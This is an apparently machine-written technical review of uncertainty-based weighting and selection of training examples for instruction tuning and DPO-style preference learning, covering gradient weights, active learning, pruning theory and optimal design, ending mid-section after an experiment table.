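# Weighting and selecting training examples by model uncertainty in instruction tuning and preference learning

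## What it means to treat training examples unequally

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text from very large collections of writing. Fine-tuning then turns it into a system that answers questions and follows requests, using much smaller datasets that people or other models have written, rated or filtered. The usual procedure counts every example in these datasets equally, so an exercise the model already solves every time counts as much as one it gets wrong, and a comparison on which all raters would agree counts as much as one on which they would be evenly split.

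Researchers have proposed many ways to treat training examples unequally. Most compute a number from the model, such as its uncertainty about an example or the size of its error, and use it to decide which examples to label, keep or weight more heavily. It is still unclear whether this produces a better model than random selection with the same number of labels or the same compute.

### Instruction tuning and its loss

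Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model on instructions paired with example answers. The model predicts each answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For an instruction $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\ell(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to the next token, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before it. A token that the model predicts with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, and one that it predicts with probability 0.1 adds 2.30. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, pretraining uses the same loss. The main change is that the trainer masks the instruction, so the model learns to produce answers and does not learn to predict what users type.

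Even this loss weights examples unequally. If the training code averages over all the answer tokens in a batch, an answer of 500 tokens counts ten times as much as an answer of 50. The logarithm also weights tokens unequally. It pushes up the model's raw score for the correct token with a gradient of size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model already gives the token. The gradient is 0.9 for a token at probability 0.1 and only 0.01 for a token at 0.99. Material therefore contributes less to training as the model learns it, even without a selection scheme, but processing it still takes the same amount of compute.

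### Preference pairs, reward models and DPO

Many qualities of a good answer are easier to recognise than to write down, so preference learning uses comparisons instead of example answers. A preference pair is a prompt and two responses, with a label marking one response as better. The label may come from a human rater or from a judge, a model that stands in for the rater.

To learn from such pairs, trainers need a rule that connects the quality of two responses to the chance that a rater prefers one of them. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and sets

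$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Two responses with equal scores are each preferred half the time, and a response that scores 2 points higher is preferred 88% of the time. A reward model is a language model with a small extra output layer that produces the score. Its training loss on a pair is $-\log\sigma$ of the reward gap, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the reward gap is the score of the preferred response $y_w$ minus the score of the rejected response $y_l$. Reinforcement learning can then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the starting model. A constant $\beta$ sets the strength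 of that penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best model under the drift penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,h(x,y) + c(x), \qquad h(x,y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

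Here $h$ is the log-ratio, which is positive when the model gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does.

The term $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. What remains is the implicit reward gap, which anyone can compute from the probabilities of the two models:

$$m = \beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big],$$

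where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio for the model in training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly, as if it were its own reward model, using the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ on each pair.

### The weights already inside DPO

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The derivative of $m$ with respect to the parameters is $\beta$ times the difference between two gradients, one for each response. Multiplying the two gives the gradient of the loss on one pair:

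$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, which raises the preferred response and lowers the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that differs from pair to pair. The entropy in the last column below measures how unsure the model is about which response is preferred, without using the label.

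| Implicit reward gap $m$ | Predicted chance that the label is right | Loss | Gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ | Entropy of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

A pair the model ranks incorrectly by 2 points gets 7.4 times the weight of a pair it ranks correctly by 2 points. The weights become unequal during training. When training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so every gap is zero and, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) points out, every pair has weight one half.

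Lambert derives this same weight in his textbook and also writes that DPO gives every pair "equal weight". Both are correct. The loss sums the pairs with equal coefficients, regardless of how strong the rater's preference was, but the gradient weights them unequally because the model's own gaps differ from pair to pair.

The gap includes the factor $\beta$, so $\beta$ also affects how unequal the weights are. If two pairs have log-ratio differences of −20 and +20 before multiplication by $\beta$, then $\beta = 0.05$ gives gaps of −1 and 1, and the first pair gets 2.7 times the weight of the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gaps are −2 and 2, and the ratio is 7.4. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same effect for a DPO variant that divides log-probabilities by response length: a larger $\beta$ strengthens the updates on wrongly ranked pairs and makes the updates on correctly ranked pairs shrink faster.

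Rafailov and colleagues thought the weight was important because the language model could degenerate into meaningless output when they trained it with a naive version that lacked the weight. This is evidence against removing the weight, but a different one might do better, for two reasons. First, the weight depends on the label, so a mislabelled pair keeps a high weight for as long as the model ranks the responses correctly. Second, the weight does not measure uncertainty. The model is equally unsure at gaps of −2 and 2, but the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A scheme that favoured uncertain pairs would put the most weight on gaps near zero.

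### Three places to intervene

A developer can treat training examples unequally at three points. The first is before labelling, when prompts are plentiful and labels are scarce. Active learning uses the current model to choose which unlabelled examples to send to raters, by a formula called an acquisition rule. Truong's *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, written for a Stanford course, describes the usual loop, in which the developer trains a model on the labels so far, scores a pool of candidates, gets labels for the top ones, adds them to the training set and repeats.

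The developer may instead already hold a labelled dataset and train on only part of it. Or the developer may keep everything and multiply each example's loss by a weight $w_i$:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i.$$

Treating examples equally means setting every $w_i$ to 1, and choosing a subset means setting the other examples' weights to 0. Under plain gradient descent, doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so a fair comparison of weighted runs keeps the average weight at 1.

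Surveys do not always separate dropping examples from reweighting them. *A Survey on Efficient Large Language Model Training* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static filtering before training, dynamic selection during training, and methods that reduce labelling, but its dynamic group includes both dropping and reweighting. For questions about efficiency, it is better to separate the two, because dropping an example saves the compute of training on it, while down-weighting it generally does not.

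### Three costs

Labels are the most visible cost. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about 1 dollar or more, sometimes above 10 dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than 1 cent. Ten thousand comparisons therefore cost at least about 10,000 dollars when people label them and less than 100 dollars when a model does. A method that halves the number of labels would save at least about 5,000 dollars in the first case and less than 50 dollars in the second.

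Methods that produce the same number of preference pairs can also require different numbers of labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of building pairs when each prompt has candidate responses from 30 models. To produce one pair per prompt, random selection needs annotations for 2 responses, the recipe of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, needs 4, and a rule that pairs the best response with the worst needs all 30.

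Training compute is the second resource to count, and scoring compute is the third. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (Yin and Rush, 2024) combines them in one compute budget, which covers training on the chosen subset and scoring every candidate, including those the method discards. The unit is the forward pass, one run of the model over an example without any learning. Matching words between texts takes almost no compute. Scoring an example by the model's loss takes about 1 forward pass, and scoring it by gradients takes the equivalent of about 3, roughly as much compute as training on it.

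These figures affect selection considerably. Suppose a developer has 100,000 labelled examples of similar length and wants to train on the best 10,000.

- Training on the chosen 10,000 costs about 30,000 forward passes.
- Scoring all 100,000 by loss, with the same model, costs another 100,000. For the total of 130,000 the developer could have skipped the scoring and trained on about 43,000 random examples.
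- Scoring by gradients costs 300,000, as much as training once on the entire dataset.
- Scoring by loss with a model a tenth of the size costs the equivalent of about 10,000. The total would then pay for only about 13,000 random examples.

Whether selection is worthwhile depends heavily on how small the scoring model can be and whether the developer can reuse the scores for several training runs. Active learning also requires extra computation that is easy to overlook. Melikidze and colleagues' pipeline generates responses from all 30 models before it picks two to compare, whereas a developer who wants a random pair can draw two models first and generate only those responses.

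### What the scores measure

Most methods build on a handful of basic scores. Suppose a model gives probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ to the possible labels of an example.

- Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is high when the model spreads its probability widely.
- The margin is the highest probability minus the second highest. A small margin means that two labels are nearly tied.
- The loss, $-\log p$ of the correct label, is high when the model is wrong. It needs the label, so active learning cannot use it.
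- Ensemble disagreement comes from several models, or several output layers on one model, that each make a prediction. One common version takes the entropy of their average prediction and subtracts the average of their separate entropies.

In this literature, "difficulty" usually means a score of this kind, computed from a model's loss, probabilities or gradients. When a label has two possible values, entropy and margin always rank examples in the same order. With three values, the rankings can differ. Suppose raters can answer "first response", "second response" or "tie", and an ensemble of two models predicts the answers for four items, A to D. The two models make identical predictions for A, B and D. For C, one model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the other gives them 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05.

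| Item | Average prediction | Rater's answer | Entropy | Margin | Loss | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | first | **1.09** | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0 |
| B | 0.48, 0.47, 0.05 | first | 0.86 | **0.01** | 0.73 | 0 |
| C | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | first | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.51 | **0.23** |
| D | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | second | 0.38 | 0.82 | **2.53** | 0 |

If only one item can be selected, each score leads to a different choice. Item D ranks clearly first by loss but last by entropy and by margin. Two papers can therefore both report that they "select hard examples" while selecting almost none of the same ones.

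### Two kinds of uncertainty

Items A and C differ in a way that matters for labelling. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use a fair coin toss as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data one collects. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. A person who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find the answer in a dictionary.

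In preference data, genuine disagreement among raters is like the randomness of the coin. On item A, both models predict the same three-way split, so according to this ensemble the uncertainty is all aleatoric and another label would teach them little. On item C, the total entropy is 0.82. The two models' individual entropies average 0.59, and the remaining 0.23 comes from disagreement between them. At least one model must be wrong about C, and a label would help to show which. This is why disagreement between models is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues measure it as the standard deviation of the scores from an ensemble of small networks that share one frozen language model.

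Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that ensemble disagreement can reflect the training procedure instead of the true epistemic uncertainty. In one regime the disagreement shrinks to zero while the uncertainty remains, and in another it depends on the random numbers that initialised the networks. Young also shows that more data may fail to reduce epistemic uncertainty if it comes from the wrong place. In the proof, a hidden coin toss fixes every label in one region of inputs, but all the training data come from another region, where the labels are pure noise. More data from the second region can never reveal the result of the toss, though a single label from the first region would. If a small share of the training data comes from the informative region, say 1 in 10,000, a random sample needs on the order of 10,000 labels before it helps much. This favours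 targeted labelling if the acquisition rule can find the region, but it also suggests that a developer may need new prompts more than a better ranking of the old ones.

### Why random choice is the test

Papers on data selection often report that a small subset matched the full dataset. Luo and colleagues, for instance, list a method called AlpaGasus that reached comparable performance with 17% of the original data. This result alone doesn't show that the selection rule works, because if the dataset is highly redundant, almost any 17% would do as well.

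The random baseline removes this ambiguity. The experimenter draws a subset of the same size uniformly at random, trains a second model on it in the same way, and compares the two models. A random subset is hard to beat because, on average, it has the same mixture of topics, lengths and difficulty as the whole dataset, while the highest-scoring examples may be mostly long mathematics problems or labelling errors. A single draw can be unusually good or bad, so a careful experimenter repeats it several times and reports the spread of results.

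"The same size" has to be measured in the resource that the method is meant to save. For active learning, the random baseline should use the same number of labels. For a method meant to save compute, the baseline should also get the compute spent on scoring, which in the example above means comparing about 43,000 random examples with 10,000 selected ones. Weighting schemes drop no examples, so their natural baseline is the same dataset with equal weights and an equally careful search for the learning rate and, in DPO, for $\beta$.

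## What theory predicts about unequal treatment

Importance sampling changes how often a model sees each training example but not the average loss, so it speeds up training toward the same model. Keeping only the hard examples, or only the easy ones, changes the loss and therefore the model. This can bring larger gains, but they are proven only under conditions that a developer often cannot check.

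### Importance sampling

Training estimates the gradient of the average loss from a few examples at a time. Let example $i$ out of $N$ have gradient $g_i$. If the trainer draws it with probability $p_i$ and multiplies its gradient by $w_i = 1/(Np_i)$, the expected update is

$$\sum_i p_i\,\frac{g_i}{Np_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i.$$

When each sampled gradient is divided by $Np_i$, the expected update is the ordinary average gradient, so the sampling probabilities $p_i$ affect only the noise. The second moment of the update (its expected squared length) is $\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \|g_i\|^2/p_i$. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018) explain in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal* that it is smallest when $p_i$ is proportional to the gradient norm $\|g_i\|$, the length of the example's gradient.

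If ten of 100 examples have gradient norm 10 and the other ninety have norm 1, the second moment under uniform sampling is $(10 \cdot 100 + 90 \cdot 1)/100 = 10.9$. The norms add up to 190, so the best scheme draws each of the ten large examples with probability 10/190 and weight 0.19, and each of the others with probability 1/190 and weight 1.9. Every weighted gradient then has length 1.9, and the second moment falls to $1.9^2 = 3.61$. The variance is the second moment minus the squared length of the average gradient, which is the same under both schemes, so the variance falls by a factor of at least 3. A batch of 10 examples drawn this way is no noisier than a uniform batch of 30.

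The ten large examples receive 53% of the draws, but each draw counts about a fifth as much as usual. Using the same sampling without these weights would give the ten examples 53% of the loss instead of 10%, which changes the training goal.

Exact gradient norms take a lot of computation, so Katharopoulos and Fleuret replace them with an upper bound that can be computed in one forward pass. Their procedure draws $B$ candidates at random, scores them, and trains on a batch of $b$ sampled by score. If this reduces noise as much as a batch $\tau$ times larger would, it saves computation when $B + 3b < 3\tau b$, measured in forward passes. In the example, $\tau$ is about 3. With 100 candidates and a batch of 32, the procedure takes 196 passes, against 290 for a uniform batch with equally low noise. With a batch of 16, it takes 148 against 145, so it no longer saves computation. In experiments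 on image classifiers and a recurrent network, the procedure reached test errors 5% to 17% lower, in relative terms, than uniform sampling did in the same time.

Their method starts with uniform sampling because the gradient norms are all about equal early in training. Gradient size is also the basis for a bound on DPO gradients in terms of the variance of preferences, and for skipping reinforcement-learning tasks that a model always or never solves.

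### Why dropping the weights can help

*Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) studies selection when labels are expensive. A developer has many unlabelled examples and a surrogate model that guesses their labels better than chance. The developer selects a share of the examples, buys labels for them and trains on them. Weighting each selected example by the inverse of its selection probability keeps the loss unbiased, as in importance sampling. When examples far outnumber parameters, the best unbiased scheme favours examples with a large expected influence on the fitted parameters, and it never does worse than a random sample of the same size.

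Kolossov and colleagues prove that selection without the weights can beat this scheme by an arbitrarily large factor. A regression with one parameter shows why. Let $y = \theta x$ plus noise, with $x$ spread evenly between −1 and 1, and suppose the developer can label a tenth of the data. Their formulas give these errors in the estimate of $\theta$:

| How the developer picks the 10% | Squared error, relative to labelling everything |
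|---|---|
| At random | 10.0 |
| More often for $x$ far from zero, with inverse weights | 7.5 |
| The $x$ furthest from zero, without weights | 3.7 |

Points far from zero give the most precise estimate of the slope. The inverse weights reduce the influence of these points, which loses part of the advantage.

Dropping the weights is safe here because the true relationship is a straight line. If it were a curve, a line fitted to the outer points would have a different slope from one fitted to the whole dataset, and more data would not remove the difference. In general, dropping the weights is safe only if the parameters that best fit the selected examples also best fit the whole population.

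For preference data, this condition is a strong reason to avoid selecting by loss. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the first response in each of 100 pairs of the same kind, so about 75 labels favour the first response and 25 the second. If a developer with a good model keeps the quarter of the pairs with the highest loss, only the 25 minority labels remain, and the next model learns the opposite of what most raters prefer. Entropy and margin do not depend on the label, so selecting by them cannot cause this failure. The selection rules in Kolossov and colleagues' theory do not use the labels either.

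Kolossov and colleagues show that, in their setting, a subset cannot beat the full dataset if the model has the right form, as when a straight line is fitted to a straight-line relationship. For models with the wrong form, they construct cases in linear and logistic regression where a selected subset gives a lower error than all the data. A selected subset also beat the full dataset in an image-classification test with 34,345 training examples. In that test, a surrogate trained on 1,472 examples worked about as well as one trained on 14,720.

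They also show that the less a developer trusts the surrogate's uncertainty, the closer the selection should be to random. Suppose the surrogate predicts a positive label with probability 5% for one group of inputs and 45% for another group of the same size. If these probabilities are exactly right, the best plan is to label 2.3 times as many examples from the second group. If each probability could be off by 5 points, the plan with the best worst case treats the groups as if they were at 10% and 50%, which lowers the ratio to 1.7.

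### When hard examples help and when they hurt

The regression example had plentiful data and a model with one parameter. When the number of parameters is comparable to the number of examples, Kolossov and colleagues find cases where selection should favour easy examples instead. They also find that taking only the hardest examples can fail badly even where a mild preference for hard ones helps.

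Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, worked out when it is better to keep hard examples and when it is better to keep easy ones for a perceptron, a classifier that outputs the sign of a learned weighted sum of its inputs. They assume random Gaussian inputs and a "teacher" perceptron that labels them without error. A briefly trained probe model scores each example by its distance from the decision boundary, and closer examples count as harder. A new perceptron then trains on the examples kept.

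Keeping the hardest examples beats a random subset of the same size by a wide margin when there are many examples per model weight. When there are few, keeping the hardest does worse than keeping either a random subset or the easiest. This is because easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, while hard ones refine its position, which helps only once the model has approximately found it. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same switch when they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

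The possible gain is large. With random data, the perceptron's error falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples, so cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times the data. If the developer keeps a smaller and smaller share as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept. But this requires a nearly perfect score for selecting examples. If the probe's boundary is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, so that the two disagree on about 6% of examples, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, with 11% disagreement, the threshold is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that score-based pruning in general is unsuitable once a developer keeps about 30% of the data or less.

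Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, prove for logistic regression with many features that when data is scarce, labelling the examples nearest the boundary can do worse than labelling random ones. This holds even if the labels are noiseless and the developer uses the best possible boundary to choose examples. The problem is worse when the classes lie close together.

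Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, reach a similar conclusion without counting parameters. They divide the inputs into an easy and a hard region and assume that the learner learns nothing about one region from labels in the other. Both regions follow the same learning curve, except that the hard one needs more labels to reach a given error.

Suppose the easy region holds 80% of the data and has an error of $e^{-n/100}$ after $n$ labels, and the hard region needs ten times as many labels to reach the same error. Starting from a random sample, the developer lowers the overall error by moving labels to the easy region if the total budget is below about 470 labels, and to the hard region if it is above. One more easy label lowers the overall error about eight times as much as one more hard label at a budget of 200, but only about a sixtieth as much at 1,000.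 Hacohen and colleagues prove that this switch from easy to hard must occur if, among other conditions, the error falls faster than any power law. Real learning curves often follow power laws, in which case the theorem doesn't guarantee a switch, although one can still happen.

Hacohen and colleagues experimented on images, with between one and ten labels per class in each round. The usual uncertainty-based methods did no better than random selection. A method that sorts the images into clusters and labels the most typical one from each did much better. They then tested whether the uncertainty methods failed because a model trained on so few labels cannot estimate its own uncertainty. They trained a network on every CIFAR-10 label and used its margins to choose images for a second network. Selecting images by these more accurate uncertainty estimates gave even worse results than the ordinary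 uncertainty methods.

The theory does not specify where the switch lies for a real dataset. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes an experimental test that compares two opposite strategies with random selection and uses the result to choose between them.

### Wrong labels and the price of a scorer

In Sorscher and colleagues' model, the teacher labels every example correctly. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, keep the Gaussian inputs and the linear classifier but use three different boundaries: the true one, that of the "generator" which labels the training data, and that of the "pruner" which scores difficulty. When data is plentiful and both the generator and the pruner are excellent, keeping the hard examples gives the lowest error of any rule that keeps the same share of the data. When the pruner is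 excellent but the generator is poor, keeping the easy examples is best.

A poor generator makes most of its mistakes near the boundary. If its boundary is 20 degrees away from the true one, it mislabels 11% of all examples, but 39% of those 0.1 standard deviations from the true boundary and only 0.3% of those 1 standard deviation away. A developer who keeps the hard examples, which are those near the boundary, therefore also keeps many of the wrong labels.

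Dohmatob and colleagues then ask whether to prune at all. They compare keeping hard examples with keeping random ones in four situations, with little or plenty of data and with a weak or strong generator. Pruning beats using the full dataset in only one of the four, when data is abundant and the generator is strong. On ImageNet, about 1.2 million labelled photographs, they used one model as both generator and pruner. Keeping easy examples worked better when that model had been trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on all 1.2 million.

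Dohmatob and colleagues also use the theory to explain why more training data helps language models on some competition mathematics problems but not others. In one set of results, a model trained on 1,000 selected problems scored 56.7% on the AIME competition, compared with 53.3% for one trained on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest AIME problems, however, scores rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They suggest that the base model is a strong generator for typical problems and a weak one for the hardest.

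This fits the numbers but does not quite match the theory. In the theorems, the generator is whatever labels the training data, and Dohmatob and colleagues themselves write that a large separate model produces the solutions in such pipelines. The base model's weakness at hard problems therefore does not make those solutions wrong. The figures also include no run on 1,000 random problems from the same pool, so they do not show how much the selection contributed.

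*Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (Cui and Lu, 2026) accounts for the labels needed to train the scoring model, which most of these analyses leave out. A developer with 1,000 labels might use 100 on random examples to train a scorer, use the scorer to choose 900 more examples, and train the final model on all 1,000. Too few labels at the start produce a bad scorer, and too many leave few for the examples it picks. For linear models on Gaussian data, Cui and Lu calculate the error for every split and find that the best one lies between these extremes. They find the same trade-off with chest X-rays. The error can also fall, rise and fall again as the scorer's share of the labels grows, so trying two or three splits may not find the best one.

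### What one comparison label is worth

Fisher information measures how precisely one label can pin down an unknown quantity, in this case the reward gap $m$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers the first response with probability $p = \sigma(m)$. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $m$ is $1-p$ if the rater prefers the first response and $-p$ otherwise. Its mean square is the Fisher information of one label:

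$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p).$$

This peaks at 0.25 for a tie, where the logistic curve is steepest and a small change in the gap changes the raters' choices most. Near-ties therefore seem the best pairs to label for measuring the size of the gap, but they need the most raters when a developer only wants to know which response is better. The last column below gives the number of raters needed for their majority to be right 95% of the time.

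| Chance that a rater prefers the better response | Reward gap | Fisher information per label | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.250 | about 6,800 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.248 | about 270 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.090 | 3 |

A label on a pair with a preference probability of 0.55 carries 2.75 times as much information as one at 0.90, but determining which response is preferred takes about 90 times as many labels. More information per label makes the estimate of the gap between the responses more precise. However, the gap is only 0.20 at 0.55, compared with 2.20 at 0.90, so the estimate must be about eleven times more precise to establish the gap's sign. Near a tie, the number of labels needed grows as the inverse square of the margin, which is the distance of the probability from one half. Moving from 0.55 to 0.51 makes the margin five times smaller, so it takes 25 times as many labels.

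Labelling near-ties therefore makes sense mainly if the labels also improve the model's predictions on other pairs. The simplest model of this effect represents each response as a vector of features and its reward as a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights $\theta$. If $z$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the reward gap is $z^\top\theta$, and one label contributes $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to the information about $\theta$. Two copies of the same response tie exactly, but their $z$ is zero, so the label adds no information. The most informative pairs have responses with very different features and nearly equal rewards.

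Statisticians have long studied how to divide a budget of measurements in such models. Let $\lambda_z$ be the share of labels that goes to pair $z$, and let

$$H(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z\, p_z(1-p_z)\, zz^\top$$

be the information they provide together. D-optimal design makes the determinant of the information matrix as large as possible, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible values for $\theta$. G-optimal design minimises the largest uncertainty about any single pair's gap. Its classical form leaves out the factor $p_z(1-p_z)$ and uses $A(\lambda) = \sum_z \lambda_z zz^\top$:

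$$\min_\lambda\;\max_z\;\sqrt{z^\top A(\lambda)^{-1}z}.$$

### Where the confidence interval lies

Both designs look only at how wide the confidence intervals are. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that their location matters too. If an interval for the reward gap lies entirely above zero, the developer already knows which response is better, however wide the interval is. Consider three pairs:

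| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Interval | Half-width minus size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | **2.5** | 0.5 to 5.5 | −0.5 |
| B | **0.2** | 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 to 3.5 | **0.5** |

A rule based on the widest interval selects A, which needs no more labels. Ordinary uncertainty sampling selects B, the pair with the smallest estimated gap. Zhao and Jun's simpler algorithm selects C, the pair with the largest value in the last column, which is how far the interval must shrink to exclude zero.

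Their second algorithm builds the same idea into the design objective:

$$\min_\lambda\;\max_z\;\frac{\sqrt{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}}{|z^\top\theta|}.$$

Unlike the G-optimal objective, this one uses the Fisher information of comparisons and divides each pair's uncertainty by the size of its gap. A pair with a gap of 2 is therefore allowed ten times the uncertainty of a pair with a gap of 0.2. The true $\theta$ is unknown, so the algorithm works in rounds. In each round it estimates $\theta$, sets aside the pairs whose estimated gap is above a threshold, and halves the threshold. After the last round it collects a new label for every label collected so far, because the confidence bound is valid only if earlier labels did not influence the choice of pairs. This doubles the number of labels the main phase needs.

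Far fewer labels can be enough when only a few pairs are hard. Zhao and Jun analyse $d$ pairs with unrelated features, where one pair has a small gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. Up to logarithmic factors, a rule based on width needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps measuring every pair as finely as the hardest one. Their simpler algorithm needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, the width rule needs 10,000 labels and the simpler algorithm needs 200.

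Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any reliable method needs. If the gaps are moderate, the main term in the guarantee for their design-based algorithm stays within a constant factor of this bound. By their formula, the factor is 1.2 when no gap exceeds 2 and 19 when gaps reach 5.

These results assume that the features are known and fixed, that some $\theta$ describes the raters exactly, and that no pair is an exact tie. They also assume that the developer wants to rank every pair correctly, which seems the most questionable assumption for language models. Under this goal, most of the labels go to the pairs where a mistake loses the least reward. Misranking two responses whose rewards differ by 0.04, for example, loses only 0.04 points. Zhao and Jun defend the goal by arguing that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses as well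 as pick out the best one. A developer who cares only about the quality of the final answers could reasonably leave the near-ties unresolved.

### What the theorems leave out

Sorscher and colleagues measure how plentiful data is by the number of examples per weight. By this measure, fine-tuning a language model is always short of data. With 10,000 examples and 7 billion weights, there is one example for every 700,000 weights, so the theory would favour easy examples. But this measure leaves out what the model learned in pretraining. In one of their experiments, a pretrained vision model fine-tuned on the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 matched or beat the same model fine-tuned on all of it, as the theory would predict for plentiful data. The theorems do not show how to convert pretraining into an equivalent number of examples, so a developer cannot use them to determine which case applies.

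Fine-tuning also changes a network's internal features, whereas the linear theories keep them fixed. Which examples are hard, and which ones help the model learn others, can therefore change during training. Dohmatob and colleagues list non-linear models as future work. Hacohen and colleagues' separate regions are just as unrealistic for a language model, which uses the same weights for easy and hard requests and may get better at one kind by training on the other.

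Difficulty has a clear meaning when there is one decision boundary and each example lies at some distance from it. It is harder to define for instructions, which can have many good answers, each hundreds of tokens long. A high loss may mean that the task is hard, or that the answer is wrong or just phrased unusually, and these two cases call for opposite treatment.

Another gap is the coverage of classes and skills. Every difficulty score that Sorscher and colleagues tested on ImageNet made class sizes more unequal, which hurt the results until they used the images' class labels to partly rebalance the subsets. Instruction datasets often have no such labels, so a score could remove most examples of a skill without anyone noticing.

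For preference data, the theory covers only the reward model. A language model trained against that reward model will produce new responses, some of them unlike anything in the labelled pairs, and a labelled pair is useful only if it makes the scores of those responses more accurate. Zhao and Jun leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final language model.

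## Experiments that select instruction data by the model's own uncertainty

Loss alone cannot distinguish hard tasks from wrong or oddly worded answers. Most scores for instruction data therefore compare the model's behaviour under two conditions, such as with and without the instruction, or across several answers to the same prompt. The basic designs date from 2023 and 2024 and were first tested on models that are now obsolete. Three methods from 2026 refine them. Nearly all the experiments use pools of 50,000 to 100,000 examples, and several of the scores stop beating random selection in much larger pools.

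### Sensitivity to the wording of an instruction

Kung, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Active Instruction Tuning*, selected whole tasks, where a task is one instruction with many inputs. The model first answers an input under the full instruction. The method then deletes each word of the instruction with probability 0.2, measures how probable the same answer is under the damaged instruction, and repeats this 20 times. The task's score is the average change in probability over $n$ inputs and $k$ damaged instructions:

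$$U = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|p_{i,0} - p_{i,j}\big|.$$

Here $p_{i,0}$ is the probability of the answer under the full instruction and $p_{i,j}$ is its probability under damaged version $j$. If an answer has probability 0.60 under the full instruction and 0.55, 0.20 and 0.45 under three damaged versions, the changes average 0.20. The idea is that a model that knows a task can recognise it from most of the instruction's words. Computing the score does not require knowing the correct answer.

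The main experiment used 756 English training tasks from a public collection and 119 other tasks for testing. Kung and colleagues started with 68 random tasks and added 68 per round. Each time, they trained a new model, a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5. They scored the models by Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with reference answers, and averaged the scores over five random seeds.

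| Training tasks | Random tasks | Most uncertain tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 136 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| 204 | 46.1 | 46.7 |
| 272 | 47.0 | 47.9 |
| 340 | 47.6 | 48.4 |

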